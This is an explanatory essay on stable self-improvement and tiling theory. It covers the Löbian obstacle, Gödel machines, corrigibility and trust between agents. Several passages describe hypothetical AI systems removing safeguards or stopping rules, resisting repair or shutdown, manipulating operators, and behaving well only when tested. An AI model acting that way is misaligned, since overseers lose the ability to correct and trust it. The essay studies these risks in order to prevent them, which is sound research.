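# Stable self-improvement and tiling in AI systems, and whether they are the priority now

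## What is stable self-improvement, and what does tiling mean?

Stable self-improvement is the AI safety problem of how to build AI systems that, with very high probability, preserve their goals and safeguards when they rewrite their own programs or design their replacements. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks how to build an agent that rationally pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and almost certainly pursues the same goal afterwards. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions according to some goal or preference over outcomes, such as a chess program. It need not be conscious or have a humanlike mind.

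Most of the theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* why the problem might matter. People may build a generally intelligent system that later creates or becomes a superintelligent one (smarter than the best human minds in practically every field), rather than ever specifying the superintelligent system directly. The later system's reliability would then depend on how well the earlier one reasoned when it made the change.

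### Editing oneself as building a successor

A theory of self-improvement doesn't need to treat editing one's own code as a special kind of act, because it can treat it as building a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff give the example of an agent that wants a road to a certain city. The agent could attach stronger arms to itself, or it could build a replacement with the same goal and stronger arms. Either way, a machine that wants the road and has stronger arms lays the paving stones.

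In the theory, a program that edits itself is an agent that builds a successor and switches over to it. The successor just shares most of its code and runs on the same hardware. The agent can therefore make this decision like any other, by comparing the outcomes it expects with and without the successor, and nobody has to settle whether the result is "still the same" agent. The same theory then covers a small patch, a complete rewrite and a separate machine built to carry on the work.

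The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI system able to improve itself has reason to fear the more capable system that would result, mostly for the same reasons people have to fear AI systems more capable than themselves. He allows that some systems might be unable to recognise the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem (getting a system to pursue what its designer intends) and so improve themselves without risk.

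### Trust and tiles

In this literature, one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance. This is narrower than everyday trust. The road-builder trusts its successor if it would leave the new machine as it is, even when free to change anything about it.

Tiling is the formal study of when this happens. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them in itself or in its successors. The name comes from a comparison in Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory*, which likens agents that build successors very similar to themselves to the repeating tiles on a tessellated plane. The mathematical argument uses induction. Suppose one can prove that any agent with some property P will only choose successors that also have P. Then if the first agent has P, so does every later agent in the chain. The hard part is proving the claim about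 successors for agents that resemble anything one might build.

Suppose the road-builder's only goal is the road, but its designers have added, as an afterthought, a rule that it must stop when a foreman tells it to. A successor without the rule would finish sooner, so the agent has a reason to build one. Its goal tiles but the stopping rule does not. In *seeking collaborators*, a call for people to join work on tiling, Abram Demski argues that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are effectively in a fight with it and have to keep it from ever getting the chance. Demski concludes that safety precautions ought to be self-preserving even if the designers never plan to let the system modify itself.

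Demski also uses tiling to test theories. If an agent would choose to change itself to a different design, that counts against its original design. By Demski's account, this test rules out most existing decision theories, which are rules for getting from beliefs and preferences to a choice. The test also applies when a person decides whether to rely on an AI system, since that too is one mind deciding whether to leave another as it is. Demski hopes that sufficiently realistic theorems would yield principles for that case.

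### What has to stay stable

"Stable" can refer to the agent's goal, to the quality of its successor's reasoning, or to the engineering that turns a design into a running system. One can be stable without the others, and a result about one may have no bearing on the others.

Preserving the goal looks like the easiest of them, at least for a capable agent. Christiano gives the argument in terms of a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes. Agent A, which wants U to be high, is considering whether to create agent B. The quantity A needs is

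$$E[U \mid B \text{ exists}],$$

the value of U that A expects if B exists. For A this is one more empirical estimate. If B also maximises U, a competent A will see that B's existence tends to be good, and if B would pursue something else, A can see that as well and decline to build it. Soares and Fallenstein agree that agents have incentives to preserve their preferences by default, but they present this as a hazard: the incentive is just as strong when the preferences conflict with what the programmers intended. A harmful goal can tile perfectly well.

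Christiano's argument assumes that A estimates well, so it depends on whether A's reasoning can be trusted. Two agents can share exactly the same goal while one of them reasons badly, and a bad reasoner that wants the road may still run it into a swamp. An agent also cannot certify its successor just by noting that the two reason alike, because it cannot formally hold that whatever it believes is true. For agents that act on proofs, this leads to the Löbian obstacle, which is that such an agent seems able to trust only successors with weaker reasoning than its own.

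A flaw in reasoning might also perpetuate itself. If designers left out some pattern of reasoning that people accept, the first system would regard that pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano describes this worry but doubts it, because he thinks a system interested in accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. That reply seems fair for patterns that improve prediction, but it less clearly covers patterns that bear mainly on how a system should regard its own conclusions. Christiano, however, thinks people learn even self-trust from their own track record.

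Engineering faults are a separate problem, because an agent can have the right goal, reason well about a design, and still put a bug in the code. Christiano thinks the worst cases are errors that would conceal themselves, where the new system behaves almost exactly as intended but optimises something subtly different. He expects these bugs to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general. A tiling theorem doesn't protect against them, because a theorem about a design applies to a program only if the program implements the design. Program verification is the field that checks whether it does. Soares and Fallenstein thought this work was crucial but left it out of their agenda, primarily because an active community was already studying it.

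### The Vingean principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want to write a program that plays better than any human therefore have to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided. As the program gets stronger, they become more confident that it will win and less sure what it will play next.

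Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this into a requirement for theories of self-improvement. An agent must be able to trust a successor whose specific actions it cannot predict. They called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes how Deep Blue's programmers did something similar. They reasoned about how the machine searched through possible continuations of a game, and came to a justified but abstract belief that it was searching effectively for winning moves.

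In a comment on the first of these Arbital pages, a reader objects that a person with pencil, paper and enough patience could carry out Deep Blue's computation by hand and so predict each move exactly. That is true, and it shows that the principle concerns reasoners with limited time, which includes every real agent. An agent that had enough time to work out in advance everything its successor would do would also have little use for the successor's greater intelligence.

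Mathematically, the principle means that the successor's actions may appear in the predecessor's reasoning only inside quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"). The predecessor may base its approval on a proof that *every* action its successor takes will meet some condition, but not on a proof that the successor will take a particular action. This excludes some standard tools. Backward induction, for instance, evaluates a plan by checking what each later decision-maker would do, which the predecessor cannot work out. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, raises the same objection to expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent. Christiano's estimate of E[U | B exists] avoids this objection only if A can arrive at it without working through B's moves, just as a spectator can expect Deep Blue to win without predicting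 how it will play.

The complaint explains why early work concentrated on agents that use formal proofs. MIRI considered proofs the best model of abstract reasoning then available, though it thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on them. Soares and Fallenstein use two military systems to illustrate the gap such work has to close. Existing verification techniques could ensure that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an AI general that has to run an entire war, and is free to invent strategies nobody expected, would be a different kind of problem.

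### Origins

The idea behind this work is older than MIRI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones in turn, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good was in favour, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Stable self-improvement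 is the problem of making that condition, which Good stated for the first machine, hold for the later ones too.

Nearly four decades later the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Its initial software has two parts, a problem solver that deals with the environment and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically

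$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \,\Big|\, s, Env\right].$$

This utility is the total reward r that the machine can expect between now and the end of its lifetime at time T, given its own state s and the state of the environment; μ is the possibly unknown probability distribution that governs how the environment behaves. The proof searcher generates pairs of a candidate rewriting program and a proof until it finds a proof that running the program now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs the program, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

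Schmidhuber shows that such a rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search strategy. This is because switching now has to be proved better than leaving the software as it is, and leaving it includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that for sufficiently rich axioms some truths have no proof, and a machine with realistic resources will also miss proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. That is hard to reconcile with ordinary software engineering, where people keep changes that work when tested. The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff addresses a different problem, which is what an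 agent that acts on proofs would have to prove about a successor that will also act on proofs.

### Programs that edit themselves and laboratories that train successors

Working programs that edit their own code now exist, mostly without using proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, studies coding agents that modify their own codebases and grow a tree of modified versions. Earlier systems of this kind favoured the branches that scored best on software engineering benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between that score and a version's potential for further self-improvement, so a version that scores well may not lead to better ones. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin proposes requiring a proof for each modification, and sees recent progress in verification and large language models as an opportunity to do this.

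A laboratory in which one model helps to train the next is a looser case of self-improvement. The older model may write training code or run experiments, and AI systems already do some of this work, but people set the aims and decide what to release. Much of the new model's behaviour comes from training and is not written line by line. Tiling theory assumes an agent that evaluates a successor and decides whether to build it. This assumption fits a self-editing program fairly well, but it fits a laboratory only to the extent that the laboratory leaves such decisions to its models.

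One commenter on Demski's post put current deep learning in a separate category, in which people do not understand the learned algorithm but the training procedure stays fixed. The commenter suggested that guarantees might be easier to obtain there than for full self-improvement. Someone replied more pessimistically that if nobody knows what algorithm training has produced, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views about recursive self-improvement.

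Demski and Christiano disagree about how hard stable self-improvement is and whether researchers should work on it first. Demski calls tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, and knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. Christiano expects a reasoner of human ability to handle self-modification as a special case of decision-making under uncertainty, and would rather put the effort into other safety problems.

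## Why might reliable self-modification be the central safety question?

The case for Demski's side of this disagreement comes mostly from work that Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Soares did at MIRI between 2013 and 2015, and from what Demski has written since 2024. Put together, it is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will do most of the work of designing their successors.
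2. A successor inherits the flaws of the system that designed it, and may defend them.
3. Flaws accumulate over the generations.
4. Human checking weakens as the systems outgrow it.
5. So safety in the long run depends on the reliability of the step from one system to the next.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worried mainly about small risks that add up as a system rewrites itself many times. Fallenstein and Soares focused on whether a system can reason soundly about a successor smarter than itself. Demski starts from safeguards and asks whether a system that has them would keep them.

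### Who designs the successors, and what they pass on

Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to take over much of the work of designing AI, because algorithms that rival people at scientific inference and planning could also do computer science. This is an empirical forecast, so evidence about who does the work inside AI laboratories can support or undermine it. People can also deliberately make it false by keeping the design decisions for themselves. Those decisions matter more here than the share of the labour, because a system that writes little code but chooses its successor's goal has more power over that successor than one that writes nearly all the code while people choose what to train and what to train it for.

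If people keep designing each system, a flaw in one passes to the next only when people copy it. Safety would then depend on whether people can align each system they build, which may be very hard but doesn't require a theory of how AI systems evaluate their successors.

When the designer is an agent with an explicit goal, the claim that successors inherit its mistakes is mostly conceptual, since such an agent will pick successors that serve its goal, including any mistakes in it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. If the road-building agent instead judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then, it could succeed by rewriting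 its goal so that an empty field satisfies it. An agent that meets both conditions would decline to do this, because an empty field has no road in it. However, "harmless" here means harmless according to the agent's current utility function. If the programmers got that function wrong, an agent that meets both conditions will preserve the mistake.

The agent may also resist repair. Today people fix an AI system by shutting it down and changing its source code. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a system on its way to superintelligence could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents to work for it, and its programmers might then have little control over it.

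Flaws in reasoning can also pass down the chain. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares describe a formal model in which naive self-trust lets an agent put off an important task forever. Each version leaves the task to the next, even though all of them have the right goal.

A neural network that writes training code or grades another model's answers may pass on some of its dispositions, but not others, to the model it helps train, and only experiments can establish which. If flaws were never passed on, a bad system would do harm only while it was in use.

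### Errors that add up

Yudkowsky put the worry about accumulation in terms of probability in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 paper. The total risk of catastrophic failure, he wrote, should not have a significant independent component for each self-modification. The arithmetic shows why. If each of n modifications has the same independent probability p of going catastrophically wrong, the chance that at least one of them does is

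$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Over a thousand modifications, this probability is about 63 per cent if p is one in a thousand and about 0.1 per cent if p is one in a million.

Testing a modified system on sample problems leaves some such risk p at every step. Yudkowsky therefore thought statistical tests unsuitable for changes that could corrupt how a system represents or interprets its goals. A mathematical proof can fail if its axioms are false, but if they are true, it adds no significant risk at each step. If q is the chance that the axioms are false, the total risk stays near q however long the chain of modifications gets. Yudkowsky proposed something like proof only for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development. He expected early modifications to take place inside a computer chip, where conditions are highly deterministic.

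The formula assumes that p stays constant and that nobody repairs a failure, and either assumption may be wrong. If more capable systems make fewer mistakes, so that p halves with every generation, even an endless chain carries a total risk of at most twice the first p. Repair also changes the picture. Suppose that in each generation a sound system becomes flawed with probability p, and a flawed one gets repaired with probability r. The chance that the current system is flawed then settles at

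$$\frac{p}{p+r}$$

instead of climbing to one. With p at 1 per cent and r at 10 per cent, this is about 9 per cent. Systems that defend their flaws push r towards zero, and a large enough catastrophe leaves nobody to do the repairing, so Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for errors of those kinds. How p and r behave in practice is an empirical question, which experiments with long chains of modifications can address.

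If flaws do not accumulate from one system to the next, designers who got the first system right could expect the later ones to be about as safe. Most of the research effort should then go into the first system.

### The limits of checking

If people can reliably tell a bad successor from a good one, they can refuse to run the bad one, so the AI system's own judgement doesn't have to be reliable. The argument that reliable self-modification is the central safety question therefore depends on people becoming less able to tell good successors from bad ones.

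The reason to expect this is partly conceptual. According to the Vingean principle, people can't check a system smarter than they are by working out each of its actions beforehand. But that rules out only one way of checking. In Arbital's example, Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for confidence without predicting each of its moves. Whether people can find equally good grounds for systems far more general than a chess program is an empirical question.

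Soares and Fallenstein argued that good test results are not enough for very capable systems, and that designers also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well in the world. They illustrated the limits of testing with an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this design.

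Demski gives another reason on his MATS mentor page, *Abram Demski*. He writes that intelligent agents can negate empirical patterns that would otherwise be robust. For example, a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The people checking a system are also a weak point. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) warn in *Understanding Trust* that a system could remove its safeguards by manipulating people as well as by editing itself.

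### A strong thesis and a weak one

The strong thesis is that reliable self-modification is *the central question* of AI safety, meaning that it determines whether AI is safe in the long run and that other problems matter mainly through their effect on it. This thesis needs all four premises. Soares and Fallenstein came closest to it when they wrote that if a system will reach superintelligence through self-modification, its impact "depends entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about those modifications. Read literally, this is too strong, because a system could reason perfectly about its successors and still pass on a goal that nobody should have given it. Soares and Fallenstein treat specifying beneficial goals as a separate challenge.

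The weak thesis is that reliable self-modification is *a necessary part* of AI safety. When AI systems have real control over their successors, an unreliable handover can undo other safety work. The thesis assumes only that some systems will have such control and that some of the resulting errors will not be corrected. Other problems could still be harder or more urgent.

MIRI's description of its own work fits the weak thesis better. Its 2015 abstract calls reliable reasoning about future versions "one aspect" of the challenge. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda lists it as one of four topics under highly reliable agent design, with tolerance of human error and value specification under separate headings. Even a place on the agenda is weak evidence of importance, since Soares and Fallenstein chose topics partly because they were tractable and neglected. They also wanted problems that people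 could not safely delegate to AI systems. For instance, a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers should not be relied on to remove that incentive.

Soares and Fallenstein also granted that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows) would reason well about its successors too. They still wanted to verify its reasoning about successors in particular, because human reasoning is fallible and so much depends on getting this right. That seems prudent, but general progress on reliable reasoning might make self-modification reliable without separate work on it.

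### Safeguards that the system itself would keep

Demski's argument about safeguards applies even without a long chain of successors. Suppose a system has a safeguard that it would remove if it could. Its designers then have to block every attempt, which may include editing the code, building another machine without the safeguard, or talking an operator into switching it off. A more capable system will find more ways to try. Demski describes this fight in *seeking collaborators*, with the system as an opponent that its designers have to contain. If the system would leave the safeguard alone even when free to remove it, a gap in the containment is much less dangerous.

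The same reasoning applies when the designers forbid self-modification, because the prohibition is one more barrier that might fail. It may also be hard to say what the prohibition covers. A commenter on the 2013 announcement observed that any agent that takes in information about the world is implicitly modifying itself all the time. Demski's theory has moved in a similar direction. *Understanding Trust*, which he coauthored, treats self-modifying actions as a distinct class with known effects. According to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* instead has the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

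Making a safeguard self-preserving is harder than adding a rule. Soares and Fallenstein expected that an agent with a simple penalty for manipulation and deception would still have incentives to resist modification, and would find ways to do so that fell outside the technical definitions of those terms.

Demski and colleagues add that a desirable property does not usually tile on its own. A proof that the road-builder keeps its stopping rule will depend on other facts about the agent, such as how it forms beliefs and compares plans, and the proof applies to later versions only if those facts persist too. Designers therefore need an argument about the whole abstract design. They also have to say which modifications the argument covers, because an agent might keep its stopping rule when it can only adjust a few settings but drop it when it can build a new machine.

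But if the designers get a safeguard wrong, a system designed to preserve it will preserve the flawed version. Self-preserving safeguards are therefore safe only if the system is also corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist or manipulate human attempts to correct it or shut it down. Demski treats corrigibility as a form of tiling too.

### Four relations of trust

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport define trust between two "agent-moments", each of which is an agent at the time of a single decision. The two can be earlier and later stages of one agent, but they don't have to be. This definition allows tiling to be applied to four relations.

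The numbered argument is based on the **AI to AI** case, in which an AI system decides whether its successors keep its safety properties.

**Agent to agent** is the general case, in which tiling serves as a test of decision theories. Demski and colleagues give the example of causal decision theory, under which an agent judges actions by what they cause, applied to Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box, and has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one behind. Once the boxes are in place, taking both causes the agent to gain an extra $1,000, so an agent following the theory takes both and usually finds the closed box empty. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because an agent following it that could rewrite itself before the prediction would become one that takes only the closed box.

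**AI-to-human** trust, in the narrow sense of the word, is corrigibility. When a person tries to modify or shut down an AI system, the system should have no preference for interfering, whether by preventing the change, encouraging it or manipulating the person.

**Human to AI** is the relation in which a person decides whether to trust an AI system. Demski and colleagues ask whether people who built AI systems according to some proposal would have reason to want those systems to be different. This is a version of the alignment problem, because designers have no reason to change a system that pursues what they intend. Demski and colleagues suggest that this relation may matter even more than AI to AI, since results about successors can help preserve safety properties but do not identify which properties are worth preserving.

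This is another argument for the strong thesis, because tiling is central almost by definition if it includes the question of when people can justifiably trust AI systems. But the trust must be justified. A person whom a system has thoroughly deceived may also have no wish to modify it, and this meets the bare definition of trust. A useful theorem would have to rule out such cases.

It would also have to describe people realistically. Demski expects work on agents with limited computing power to bear mainly on trust between AI systems, specifically where the AI's values are completely fixed. He can imagine researchers solving that whole area without learning much about trust between people and AI. People are often unsure what they value and disagree with one another, so he wants to extend the theory to cover uncertainty and disagreement about values. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that tiling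 theorems have a long way to go before they yield significant practical advice on any of the four relations. A theorem about AI systems that trust their successors is therefore only indirect evidence that tiling can help with alignment as a whole.

### What the 2013 paper set out to do

In the paper that started the formal work, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed less than the arguments that developed around it. They did not claim that the Löbian obstacle, the Gödelian difficulty at the centre of the paper, would block AI. When a commenter on the announcement pointed out that people are intelligent without having solved the problem, someone replied that nobody had said solving it was necessary for building a general AI. The concern was with building safe AI that can modify itself.

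Yudkowsky said the paper aimed to introduce the idea of a decision pattern that reproduces itself along with its goal, and to make the deeper problems easier to state precisely by showing one specific problem with such a pattern and some partial solutions. He said the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but argued that anyone who could not answer such simple questions must also be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He compared this to chess, where a method for playing perfectly with infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who can't describe even that method is confused about the game.

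Soares and Fallenstein support the comparison with an example from computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could carry out this search in full, but his description gave programmers the concepts they needed to understand why a practical shortcut might work.

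A critic in the discussion of the announcement doubted that the formal model resembled any AI that people would actually build. The critic thought the model was about as relevant as a study of how to stop the Chinese economy from changing in ways that make it shrink, since an economy is also a powerful process that improves itself. The critic also argued that there were so many possible models of AI that work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested in a paper on self-reproducing economies if it showed how one economy could build another while all prices still derived from the same fixed set of basic values. He wanted a first formal model so that people could say exactly what was wrong with it, and he said that a list of five key properties missing from the tiling design would be significant progress.

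This is a better reply to the charge that the model is unrealistic than to the charge that it may be irrelevant. Shannon knew the rules of chess before he began, but in 2013 nobody knew what kind of system the theory would have to describe. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not be certain the chess comparison held. Another reply defending the paper conceded that whoever eventually builds AI might solve the problem as a side effect of other work. By its own account, the paper showed a way around the Gödelian difficulty for agents that act on proofs, but left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

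## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not simply trust an equal successor?

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 model, a parent agent can build an offspring with the same goal. Both agents act only on proofs, which means that neither takes an action until it has proved, within some formal theory, that the action achieves the goal. A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Standard examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians usually take as their foundation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 keeps the parent from simply approving an offspring, even one that reasons exactly as it does.

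Christiano, who doubts that the problem deserves priority, worked on it early. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he and Mihaly Barasz helped refine the research at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

### From "provable" to "true"

Suppose an agent's goal is to solve a puzzle about two registers, which are memory cells that each hold a number. The numbers must sum to 8 and multiply to 12. Success pays $20, doing nothing pays $0, and a wrong answer costs $1,000. A guess is then worth making only if it has a better than 98 per cent chance of being right, so it makes sense for the agent to wait for a proof.

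The parent could solve this puzzle itself, since the answer is 2 and 6. But suppose it would rather build an offspring to do the job. By the Vingean principle, it has to approve the offspring without working out which numbers the offspring will write. It can read the offspring's code, and the code allows the offspring to write a pair of numbers only after finding a proof, in a theory T, that the pair achieves the goal. If □φ stands for "T proves φ", the parent can establish that

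$$\text{for every action } b:\quad \text{the offspring takes } b \;\to\; \Box(b \text{ achieves the goal}).$$

To approve the offspring, it needs something slightly different:

$$\text{for every action } b:\quad \text{the offspring takes } b \;\to\; b \text{ achieves the goal}.$$

To close the gap between the two, the parent must get from □φ to φ. If it has the offspring's proof, it can repeat the proof line by line and reach φ. Here it knows only that some proof will exist. To cover every possible action at once, it needs the soundness schema for T, which is □φ → φ for every statement φ.

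The designers presumably accept this schema, or they wouldn't have given their agent the theory T. The difficulty is that the parent also reasons in T, so it would have to prove the schema about its own theory.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that has the usual kind of axioms and is strong enough to reason about its own proofs, as PA and ZFC are. It states that T can prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") only if T proves φ itself.

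The proof uses a self-referential sentence similar to "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". In symbols, L ↔ (□L → φ).
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
3. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because a proof is a finite object and T can check it.
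4. So if T proves L, it proves both □L → φ and □L, and therefore it proves φ. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself, which means that T proves □L → □φ.
5. By assumption T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 4, T proves □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, as in step 3.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves φ.

The argument works for any φ, including false ones. In the register puzzle, let φ be the false statement that writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal (they sum to 8 but multiply to 15). If the parent's theory T contained the soundness schema for itself, it would contain □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it would then prove φ, and the parent would write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000. If φ is instead "0 = 1", the instance □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,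 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

So if the parent's theory is consistent, it can't prove the general principle that would let the parent approve its equal, which is the Löbian obstacle. If the theory does prove that principle, it proves every other statement too, and the parent will approve anything.

Designers could give the parent a rule to approve any offspring that runs the same checks in the same theory. The parent could then copy itself, but the rule would not cover offspring with a better proof system. The parent would also approve offspring because they resemble it, without any argument that they achieve the goal.

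### An agent with a fallback

*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* reaches the same obstacle from a more practical design. Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a fallback policy, which can be as simple as "do nothing", and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof, in T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the fallback. An action can include rewriting the agent, which gives the next version its own suggester and fallback.

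As long as T proves only truths, the designers can see that such an agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it either followed the fallback or had a valid proof that something else was at least as good. The agent needs the same argument to judge a next version with the same design, and the argument requires the soundness schema for the next version's theory. If that theory is also T and T proves the schema, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. This is absurd, since it would make the new fallback the worst possible policy.

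Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem. It can't prove that a new Gödel machine using the same theory is consistent, so it can't justify the switch. Fallenstein and Soares found a further difficulty, which is that the machine must prove a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. If it carries on, it keeps using a theory that, as far as it can prove, might be inconsistent. An inconsistent machine could approve any action, so it might happen to approve the best one. The Gödel machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is better than leaving itself alone.

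Agents that reason with probabilities may escape this obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares still thought proof-based agents were a reasonable place to start. They wrote that formal logic is poorly suited to describing the physical world but well suited to describing source code, and they expected self-improving systems to use it to get very high confidence about what a future version's code would do. That seems plausible for particular properties of a program. It is less clear for a large neural network, because the code that runs the network reveals little about how it will behave.

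### A tower of theories

The parent can approve its offspring if the parent's theory is stronger. Take ZFC as T₀, and form each later theory by adding the soundness schema for the one before it:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \text{“for every } k,\ \Box_{T_n}\varphi(k) \to \varphi(k)\text{”, for each formula } \varphi.$$

A parent that reasons in T₇ can approve an offspring that reasons in T₆, because T₇ contains the schema the parent needs. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, since the schema is about T₆ rather than T₇. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if a certain kind of very large infinite set exists, which is the assumption mathematicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent.

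But the offspring in T₆ can approve only a successor in T₅, and so on down. After seven rewrites the line reaches T₀, and the argument can't justify another. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ only delays this. Starting from a theory that contains the schema for every finite level doesn't avoid it either, because the first successor must use some particular finite level, and the levels fall from there. Higher infinite levels have the same problem. Mathematicians number them with ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers, and any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

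Each step down also reduces what the agent can prove. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching creature that grows new ones after each cut. Every strategy eventually wins. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height but can't prove it for all heights at once, while PA with a soundness schema for PA can. An agent that moves from the stronger theory to the weaker one therefore loses the ability to settle some questions, even though it is supposed to be improving itself.

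### Herreshoff's descending sequence

Counting down runs out, but numbering the theories upwards, with the soundness schema for T₁ in T₀, the schema for T₂ in T₁, and so on forever, also fails in its simplest form. The theories are identical except for their numbering, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can therefore prove that anything provable in T₀ is also provable in T₁ and so, by the schema, true. This means T₀ proves its own soundness, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

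Herreshoff found a way to block the shift in numbering. He put a condition in front of each schema:

$$\psi(n) \to \left(\Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi \to \varphi\right).$$

Here ψ(n) is the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than PA. For any particular n, the theory Tₙ can prove ψ(n) by calculation, so the schema applies and the agent can approve its successor. But to shift a whole proof up a level, T₀ would need ψ(n) for every n at once. That amounts to the consistency of ZF, which a theory based on PA is too weak to prove. The result is an endless line of successors, each using a theory at least as strong as PA.

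The sequence is consistent. If T₀ proved a contradiction, the error would have to come from a use of the special axiom, at some level where ψ(n) is true and the next theory proves something false. The proof of that false statement would contain the same kind of error one level higher, and so on without end. A contradiction in T₀ would therefore imply that ψ(n) holds for every n, and so that ZF is consistent. A theory only slightly stronger than PA could formalize this argument and so prove that ZF is consistent, which such a theory is too weak to do.

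The drawback of the construction is that T₀ proves something false. T₀ can prove that if ψ(n) held for every n, then the shift would work and T₀ would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF contains a contradiction. Hardly any mathematician believes this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the construction as a technical advance on the obstacle, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting a real agent to reason this way.

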